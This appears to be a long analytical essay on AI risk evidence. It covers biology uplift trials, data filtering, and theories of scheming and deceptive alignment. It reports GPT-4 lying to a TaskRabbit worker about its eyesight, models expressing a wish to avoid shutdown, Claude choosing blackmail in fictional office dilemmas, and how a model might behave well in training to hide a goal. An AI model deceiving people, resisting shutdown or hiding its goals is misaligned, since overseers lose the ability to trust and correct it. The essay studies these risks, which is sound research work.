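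Other harms require physical work, but the AI needn't be the one to do it. When Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, people did the physical work. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, though the testers helped with parts of the task. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. A person can run a factory or order a crime without doing any of the physical work. This takes money, contacts and the ability to give clear instructions, mostly in words.

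Relying on people does create problems for a system with harmful aims. Workers may ask questions, refuse or go to the police, and a plan that needs many of them is hard to keep secret. The system could split the work into harmless-looking jobs, but then no worker could notice when the parts don't fit together. The system would have to check the work itself, often through photos and messages, and the Butter-Bench models failed to detect that the person they were looking for had gone. Some work, including much laboratory work, also requires skills that take years to learn.

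Machines without human-like hands can replace some of these people, because many machines already accept commands from a computer. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) describes a standard that lets any AI model operate laboratory and factory equipment. Only a handful of companies have access to the standard so far. Anthropic and Andon Labs have also begun testing whether models can fly a drone that finds and follows a target, as in aerial surveillance, which requires good steering but no manual dexterity.

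Physical skill matters most for the claim that AI could take control and keep it without human help. Such a system would need to repair power stations, make chips and replace worn-out machines, and today's robots are far from being able to do that. An AI could hold power without robots, as dictators do, if people kept obeying it out of fear, for pay or because they believed in it. Like a dictator, it could lose that power if people stopped obeying.

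Poor physical skill can itself be dangerous when a model controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations designed to bring out failures. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text. But when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

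## Biology: from written knowledge to laboratory work

Robots run by language models are still clumsy, but a model could also instruct a person who can do the physical work. Many researchers worry about this most in biology. They fear that a model could guide an untrained person through work that used to take years of study, and that this person could then cause mass deaths. Scientists have published an enormous literature on dangerous diseases, and language models have been trained on much of it.

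Sceptics answer that the hardest part of laboratory work isn't in the literature. They call it tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain from practice and seldom put into words, such as how to tell when a sample looks slightly wrong. If they are right, a model trained only on text has little of it to pass on.

The disagreement is about uplift, which researchers have measured in written tests, planning exercises and one large laboratory trial. So far they have found a large benefit in written tests and a small, uncertain one in the laboratory.

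### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It asks about practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

The scoring rule explains more of the experts' low scores than the pictures that come with some questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts scored 21.1% even on the 107 questions that need only text. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. With five statements per question, someone who judges each one correctly 75% of the time gets 24% of the questions right, while someone who judges each one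 correctly 85% of the time gets 44%. So o3 may have doubled the experts' score by judging one more statement in ten correctly.

Models also raise the scores of people who know little biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 27.7% on the virology test with language models and 5.1% with the internet alone. Across all the tests, their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper gives the gain as a factor of 4.16, but that is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

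This shows that a novice can get correct answers from a model, but not that the novice can use them, because someone who copies an answer without understanding it gets the same mark as someone who understands it.

### Plans on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a planning exercise that comes a little closer to real misuse. Small teams played attackers and wrote plans, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and all the plans had serious flaws.

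With 15 teams of three, the study could have detected only a large difference. The teams also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should treat this study and a similar one as guides to designing better research, not as definitive answers.

The models of that time are now very old. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 without it. The model clearly improved the experts' written plans, although the graders didn't consider even the best ones fully workable.

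### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The strongest evidence comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

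Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training and a short course on using language models. For the experiments, the researchers gave them only the goal of each task, and they had to work out how to reach it and what to use. They could try as often as they liked. Three core tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus, but used a harmless stand-in. A basic-skills task came at the start and a measurement task at the end. The graders didn't know which group a sample came from.

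| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Basic skills | 63 of 77 (82%) | 59 of 76 (78%) |
| First core task | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) |
| Second core task | 12 of 77 (16%) | 14 of 76 (18%) |
| Third core task | 14 of 77 (18%) | 9 of 76 (12%) |
| Measurement | 8 of 77 (10%) | 5 of 76 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |

Hong and colleagues chose the outcome in the last row as their main measure before the trial began. By that measure the models didn't help, but so few people succeeded that two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

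The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 40% of the people with models and 19% of the others would finish the core tasks. Outside forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about a third of the time.

There are more signs of a benefit in the detailed results. Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models completed the first core task, compared with 62.5% of the others, and this difference was significant. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 smaller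 steps, and more people with models than without completed each step but one.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI help raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that the true effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. I still think a small benefit is more likely than none.

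How much a small benefit matters depends on how likely an attack is without AI. A 1.4-fold increase would be alarming if several people a year already had a realistic chance of carrying one out, but a chance that is practically zero would remain so. The trial can't show which case applies, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to join the tasks into one project.

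The trial also tested only novices. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors points out that nobody has run a comparable study of whether AI helps teams of experts do something new, which would be much harder to design. The author also warns that such trials can underestimate a model, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. In this trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture. But the people who used the models most didn't do noticeably better on the first core task.

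### Clumsy hands or bad advice

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis from the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, suggests that the models' mistakes were a large part of the problem. Some readers had taken the result as proof that tacit knowledge is the barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through participants' chat logs and notebooks for the second core task, in which participants had to make some choices using only a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as getting past the first of these choices, but according to their notebooks, only 29 ended up with a combination that could have worked.

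Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 participants but 41% of the 29 who made the right choices. The manual part may therefore have been about half the obstacle it first seemed. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who made the right choices were probably also more careful at the bench.

The models often gave wrong advice at this stage, even though a text-trained system should do best on this kind of problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and they suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. No such trial with newer models seems to have appeared yet, and better advice on one task doesn't necessarily mean that more people will finish all of them.

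Other critics think that tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier. In a 2025 RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety assessments overrate it. They said much of the supposedly unwritten know-how can be put into words, and pointed to people who had done difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. In SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so it is risky to rely on attackers being inexperienced.

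A famous success is weak evidence, because people who tried and failed rarely become famous. The trial supports these critics better. In the group that had only the internet, five people completed all three core tasks within eight weeks, and more than half completed the first, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. So novices can acquire some of this know-how by practising, at least in a good laboratory with everything provided, though most still failed at the later tasks.

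Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This fits LeCun's point that people seldom write down what they do with their hands. However, people do film this work and developers can train models on video, so the sceptics' argument is stronger against text-only training than against AI in general.

Know-how also includes judgment, which models have trouble with even when no manual work is involved. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the real records of a drug or genetics project up to a decision and asked what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge.

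This is a company's own test with only 20 tasks, and a laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one. Still, the result suggests that a model can have learned the relevant facts and fail to use them when they matter. A novice doesn't know which hint to give, so for them such a model is nearly as bad as one without the facts.

### Taking the biology out of the text

All the models above had gone through post-training, and most had also learned from images, so none of these studies shows where the models' knowledge of biology came from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by training language models from scratch with and without the relevant text.

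Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, a program searched the training documents for terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main collection. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The models were otherwise alike and had no later training on conversations or rewards, so this is one of the few experiments on dangerous knowledge that isolates the effect of learning from text.

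To measure that knowledge, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The test has a flaw, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model scores each answer separately. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

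The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models recovered much less of it than models with earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. Those safeguards often fail within a few hundred training steps, and the main one in this comparison quickly stopped working even when the extra training was on unrelated encyclopedia articles. Filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps. This durability matters most for models that anyone can download, because their developers can't take them back.

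So at this size, the knowledge came from a small part of the text, and a model trained without that part didn't infer it from the rest. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, just as a strong vintage model might do better than the weak ones tested so far.

The filtered models could still use such knowledge when they were given it, and they answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Models learn to read and apply a passage from all kinds of text, so filtering out biology can't remove that ability. An agent that can search the web could get around the filter by finding such a passage itself, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could then find the passage without the model.

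The experiment tested answers to factual questions. Even the unfiltered model was far too weak to guide anyone through laboratory work, so the study can't show how much filtering would reduce uplift. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general habits such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

### Safeguards without proof

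In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. These included filters that block help with certain weapons, and better security against theft of the model's parameters. The company's reason, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, was that it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision when it released ChatGPT Agent.

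Anthropic said it had neither demonstrated the danger nor ruled it out. Its decision was therefore not an admission that its models are dangerous, although people sometimes cite such decisions that way.

A company that sees only a small chance, say 5%, that its model gives serious help can still reasonably pay for safeguards. If the harm would be enormous and the safeguards cost little by comparison, it should add them, just as a family insures a house that will probably never burn down. The presence of safeguards therefore doesn't show that the model gives serious help.

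A company's ability to rule out a danger also depends on its tests. METR's post explains that companies used to do this partly by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Once models had passed the experts, companies could no longer use these benchmarks as evidence of safety. The higher scores didn't prove that the models were dangerous either, because the benchmarks don't measure what a novice could do in a laboratory.

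Waiting for that proof is risky. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new leading models while participants were still working. Effective filters also take months to build. The METR post therefore recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, and decide in advance which results would make those safeguards essential.

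The precaution also makes later evidence harder to interpret. If nobody misuses a protected model, the protections may have worked, or the model may never have been much help. OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-2 while it withheld the full model.

### When thinking can't replace an experiment

The stronger version of the warning involves no novice, only an AI so intelligent that it could design a weapon by itself, working out on a computer what scientists would have to find out by experiment. The blogger who examined Yudkowsky's falling apple example, a computational physicist, has argued from experience in that field that calculation often can't replace measurement.

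Physicists have known the equations that govern atoms and electrons for about a century. In principle, these equations predict how any material behaves. The trouble is the size of the calculation. An exact description of n particles that can each be in two states takes 2ⁿ numbers:

50 particles: 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ numbers, or about 18,000 terabytes

300 particles: 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe

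Physicists therefore use approximations, which can be badly wrong. One of the most common gives about half the true value for silicon's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. Better methods exist, but researchers know this from comparing them with measurements. A human cell has roughly 100 trillion atoms, so nobody, however clever, will calculate its behavior exactly.

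A clever system doesn't always need an exact calculation, though. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months. It learned to do this from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over decades of experiments. Language models benefit from past experiments in a similar way when they are trained on text about them. One critic of the physicist's argument also objected that obstacles on a few routes don't prove that a smarter adversary wouldn't find another.

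The need for experiments is therefore a bigger obstacle to inventing something new than to repeating what scientists have already described. It gives little reassurance about a person following published work, which was the situation in the Active Site trial.

The need for laboratory tests also limits how far the recent success in mathematics carries over to biology. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. A laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day would need more than 14 years to test as many attempts as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from.

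Supporters of automated laboratories reply that AI systems will run the experiments themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to such a laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a protein. The model proposed experiments, machines ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and about 36,000 experiments, the cost had fallen by 40%. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* also presents building blocks for laboratories of this kind.

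The GPT-5 project supports both sides. It shows that a model can do useful laboratory research without hands, but the project took 36,000 experiments to improve something scientists already knew how to make. Automation can run many tests at once, but it can't make cells grow much faster or a disease develop sooner.

The agents must also interpret messy results correctly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks with raw data, because earlier tests used tidy images chosen for publication and could leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary lab work.

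Automated laboratories would weaken the protection that comes from people lacking manual skill, since their customers don't need that skill. These laboratories are expensive, and few companies own one. Those companies can check who their customers are and what they order, but nobody can do this for a person working alone.

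## Whether text teaches models to seek influence

Some warnings are about people deliberately misusing a model, as in biology, but others are about a model that does harm nobody intended because it seeks influence. Influence-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, access or control beyond what the assigned task needs. An agent that asks for a password its job requires isn't seeking influence, but an agent that hides a copy of the password for later is.

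Human writing describes many people and fictional machines that seek influence, so a model that learns to predict this writing also learns how they behave. It may then imitate them when a prompt puts it in a similar role, and this kind of influence-seeking requires no training beyond text.

A model might also learn a goal of its own that influence would help it achieve. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) pointed out that training keeps whatever performs well, and that performing well is a good way to gain influence. A system that sought influence could therefore get through training as easily as one that did what people wanted. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such a system, but thought it very plausible that this would happen by default.

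Rewards could also favour influence-seeking directly. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagined a company that trains one model on many kinds of tasks with human feedback. Because human raters make mistakes, the model sometimes scores higher by fooling them than by doing good work, and training reinforces the deception. A very capable model could get the highest scores by taking control of the scoring. This can happen only if the model is trained on ratings or rewards as well as text.

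### A predictor and its characters

In "Simulators", an essay published in September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus made a well-known objection to the idea that a base model seeks anything. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, earlier thinkers had sorted future AI systems into types, such as oracles that answer questions, and janus argued that language models fit none of them. In janus's view, a base model is a simulator that has learned how texts continue and simulates whatever characters fit the text.

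If a story has a thief and a detective, the same model writes both, although they have opposite aims. Its loss depends only on how well it predicts each of them. If the thief's arrest is the most likely ending, the model will probably write the arrest, so it doesn't share the thief's aim.

During pretraining, a model's predictions never change the text it receives next, so it gets no practice at steering events and no reward for it.

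The usual reply is that a character can still act, because a harness that runs the commands in a model's text will run them whether they come from the model's own goal or from a character in a story. A character that lasts only one session can also do things that outlast it, such as opening an account or leaving instructions for later sessions.

Even characters that a model rarely plays matter when many people use it. If one session in 100,000 turns into a story about a machine that escapes its owners, a company that runs 10 million sessions a day would get 100 such stories a day. Most of these characters would achieve nothing, because they appear by chance and have no accomplices or earlier plans to build on, but a sufficiently capable one might succeed in a single session.

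The simulator picture describes a model less well after post-training, which trains the model to produce one character, the assistant, nearly every time. The model then produces characters such as thieves much less often, but a flaw in the assistant will appear in nearly every session, much as a flaw in a single goal would.

### How a learned goal could stay hidden

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how a system could end up with a goal that differs from the one its developers trained it for. For example, if developers reward an AI for reaching the door in a series of mazes where every door is red, the AI may learn to go to doors or to go to red things. Both goals score equally well in those mazes, but in a maze with a blue door and a red chair, an AI that had learned to go to red things would go to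 the chair.

A more capable system might hide the difference between its goal and the intended one. In another of their examples, developers want a robot to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible. It gets five runs, and the developers can change its goal only after the first or second run. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. A robot that understood this would achieve its own goal better by behaving well in training.

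Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and list three conditions for it:

1. The system has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
2. It can work out that training is selecting it for some other goal, and roughly what that goal is.
3. It expects the threat of such changes to end eventually.

Text can help with the last two. Web pages explain in detail how companies train language models and when that training ends, so a model may learn these facts about its own situation during pretraining.

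The first condition is harder to meet with text alone, because predicting the next token well never requires a model to care about what happens after a parameter change. Hubinger and colleagues think training would be most likely to encourage a model to care about this if its actions had lasting consequences from one episode to the next. Training agents on long assignments comes closer to this than training on text does. But even an assignment that takes days can fit between two parameter changes, and then success requires planning only days ahead.

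A base model can write a character who meets all three conditions, because human spies meet them. Nobody has shown that later training would turn such a character's goals into lasting goals of the model.

### Counting possible goals

Some people think hidden goals are likely because so many are possible. Christiano gave an early version of this argument, and Joe Carlsmith developed it in a 2023 report on scheming, his word for behaving well in training in order to gain power later. An AI could have a reason to scheme whether it wanted to earn money, prove theorems or copy itself, while the goal its developers intended is much more specific. On this argument, more of the goals that lead to good scores belong to schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

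Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, showed that the same reasoning gives a false answer elsewhere. They took an experiment in which a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and 19,999 possible sums for each. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting the 992 examples right is

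19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways give nonsense on new problems. If training picked one at random, the network would practically never learn to add, but it did learn.

Networks can also represent solutions that get the training examples right but fail on new ones. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers searched for such networks and found many, often close to the one that ordinary training reaches. The ordinarily trained network got 98.5% of new examples right, while the bad ones stayed below 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

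So the number of possible goals matters only in combination with how easily training reaches each of them:

odds of a schemer = (scheming goals ÷ intended goals) × (average chance of reaching a scheming goal ÷ average chance of reaching an intended one)

If there are 1,000 scheming goals for each intended one, but training is 10,000 times less likely to reach any particular scheming goal than an intended one, the odds that training produces a scheming goal are 0.1, a probability of about 9%. If training is only 100 times less likely to reach each scheming goal, the odds are 10 and the probability is about 91%. Nobody knows either ratio, so we can infer almost nothing about the probability of scheming from the number of scheming goals alone.

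The comparison with addition has a weakness, however. A network that has failed to learn addition gives wrong answers on new problems, and researchers have spent decades finding ways to prevent this. A schemer would pass such tests because it behaves well whenever it expects to be tested. Good results on new problems of a familiar kind are also weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, as with the taxi models, whose good results did not carry over to detours. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran to the right-hand end anyway. It had learned the wrong goal, but it was not hiding that goal.

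Carlsmith puts more trust in a weaker version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways training could produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention until someone explains why it won't happen. Belrose and Pope reject this version for the same reason they reject the stronger one. The weaker version gives a reason to look for evidence, but it can't justify a high probability of scheming.

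They also doubt that an AI's goal is a separate part that training could fill with almost anything. In their example, a hospital's planning system generates many plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they argue, it wouldn't plot against the hospital's lawyers. It would find a plan that exploits a quirk of the rating program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. (That would still be bad for the patients.)

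They think the best way to predict an AI's goals is to look at the behaviour in its training data. If they are right, it is more important to know what a model learns from text about people and machines that seek power.

### Asking models about power

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic questioned language models to find out whether text teaches them to seek influence. They had a language model write 154 sets of test questions, many of them about matters that worried researchers, such as whether an AI would agree to a change in its goals. People who checked samples agreed with 90% to 100% of the model's labels for the answers. The researchers then gave the questions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, before and after various amounts of training on human ratings.

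Larger models more often gave answers that favoured acquiring resources and preserving their goals. More training on human ratings made models express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. This was an early sign that both scale and post-training could make models' answers more worrying, but those models are now very old, and their answers did not show that they would act on them.

A larger model could give more such answers without wanting anything. A conversation about shutdown with an AI resembles a science fiction scene, and a better predictor is better at continuing the scene. The study also found that larger models more often repeated a user's stated opinions back to them, so their answers depended partly on who seemed to be asking.

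A model also gives up nothing by saying that it wants influence, so its answer doesn't show what it would do to get it. Most people would say that they'd like more money, but very few rob a bank. To find out how a model acts, researchers have to give it a task in which it can either do the work properly or gain influence.

### Changing the text about AI

None of this separates the effect of text from the effects of model size or later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of text about AI by training several models from scratch and varying only that text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of English, with no images. The setup closely followed the experiment that removed dangerous biology from training text.

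To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one good and one bad action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The models answered by choosing a letter, and the researchers averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, including both orders of the options.

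They also had other language models write roughly 15 million documents in which an AI faces such a choice. The AI chooses well in half of this text and badly in the other half, and they trained each model on only one kind. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots, and usually made up about 1% of the training text. In some runs, the researchers instead added far fewer documents, in the last billion tokens of training.

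Finally, they post-trained every model the same way, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the share of bad choices on the questions based on articles and podcasts. In both columns, the prompt told the model that it was an AI.

| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
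| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the most useful effect, and much of it survived post-training. When training included these documents throughout, the share of bad choices by base models fell from 39.6% to 5.9% on the 1,503 questions from the textbook. The researchers had written no documents for those questions, so the models weren't just memorising answers.

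The evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse is weaker than it looks. The ordinary base model chose bad actions 44.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice. Among the base models in the table, only the one with bad examples at the end chose bad actions clearly more often than chance.

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by about 14 points. Some of that gap may be due to a bias towards whichever option comes first, which was strongest in the ordinary model and pulls the average over both orders towards 50%. If a model that otherwise chose badly 30.9% of the time picked the first option in 60% of cases, its rate would rise to about 35%, which would explain about 4 of the 14 points.

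The filter was also broad, removing more than 9% of the pretraining documents, including any that mentioned large language models or certain AI companies. So we can't tell from the experiment whether villains in science fiction, technical papers or something else made the difference.

The effect of adding bad examples is even harder to interpret. Adding them throughout training made the base model slightly worse on the article questions and no worse on the textbook ones. After post-training, that model made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise bad behaviour early may make a model easier to train out of it. But a model that got the bad examples at the end remained worse than the ordinary one. Anyone who wants to keep stories about evil AI off the internet would need to explain why the timing reverses the result.

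Fiction about good AI also had little effect in this experiment. The researchers tried more than 5,000 classic stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories worked far less well than documents about the type of choice in the questions, perhaps because a novel has few sentences about how the AI behaves, or because the successful documents resembled the test.

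Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller gaps may come from chance differences between runs. The models were also too weak to work as agents, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

### From answers to actions

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a more capable model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, trained another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and gave a third neither set. All three then learned mathematics, programming and reasoning from worked examples and rewards for checkable answers, with no safety training.

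On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but all did well and the differences were smaller. The order disappeared in more realistic tests. In five of seven tests based on chats and written scenarios, the model with good examples and the model with bad examples scored about the same. Each did better than the other on one of the remaining two. Tests of agents, which included chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming tasks, showed no significant difference on average.

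Surprisingly, both copies did at least as well on the chat tests as the copy trained without the extra documents. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI behaviour, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent for the model, so that later training improves the model's behaviour more easily.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's answers about power can change without its actions changing. It doesn't show that pretraining text has no effect on actions, because the researchers tried only one type of document and used only about 340 million tokens, in one block after pretraining. A larger amount mixed into pretraining from the start might have had a more lasting effect.

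### Why Claude misbehaved in fictional dilemmas

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional office dilemmas, where an AI agent could protect itself or its goal by unethical means. The researchers considered three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, other training might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining.

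The researchers think the last explanation is largely right. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They argue that when the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a story and continued as an AI in such a story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI characters with good principles, then on ordinary chats. It misbehaved less often than a model trained without the stories.

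That fits the idea that models imitate fictional machines, but it isn't proof. Good stories could correct behaviour that had another cause, just as a drug can lower a fever that wasn't caused by a lack of the drug. The researchers also point out that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, but the runs they report for this used tasks meant to make the model harmless. Training on programming or other tasks could still have contributed to the problem.

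Sonnet 4 originally behaved badly in 22% of the test dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this text lowered it to about 1%.

A very different set of examples did equally well with only 3 million tokens, about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI doesn't have to act and has nothing to gain. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In a final step, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

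The model trained on advice also did better in separate automated audits of many kinds of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had raised the test score but did not improve the audit results as much. A developer who relied on that score would have thought the model trained on dilemmas was much safer than it was.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with positive stories. In one of the dilemmas, this cut the rate of bad behaviour from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. So text in the style of pretraining data can change how a model acts as an agent, at least in tests, as well as how it answers questions.

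It isn't clear why stories worked here and did so little for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were far more capable, and that may have helped them apply a lesson from one situation to another. Anthropic's stories also described the characters' reasons and inner conflicts, while a kind companion in *Huckleberry Finn* may never face a hard choice. OpenAI's failure to change its agents suggests that capability alone isn't enough.

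Alignment training in a released model can also fail to carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never chose blackmail there, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent AI is an unsolved problem and that it is not yet known whether their methods will keep working as models improve. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

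### Tendencies and stable goals

All these experiments measure how often a model behaves badly under certain prompts. They show that text can raise or lower that rate, so it is hard to argue that pretraining gives a model knowledge but no tendencies. To have a stable goal, a model would also have to pursue the same thing across different tasks and even when it was described differently, give up other things to get it, and try another way when blocked.

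The behaviour seen so far looks more like that of janus's characters. It changed when the researchers gave the AI another name. Kutasov and colleagues also found that, even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

Good tendencies from pretraining are fragile too. Tice and colleagues gave their four main models extra training on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. All four, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI, then began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. By contrast, extra training on programming and multiple-choice questions left the rates of bad choices roughly unchanged.

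These findings make it less likely that pretraining gave the tested models a fixed drive for influence. They can't rule out a hidden goal in a more capable model, because a model that behaved well to avoid being changed would also make few bad choices. Searching for such a goal requires other methods, which researchers can test on a model whose goal they already know.

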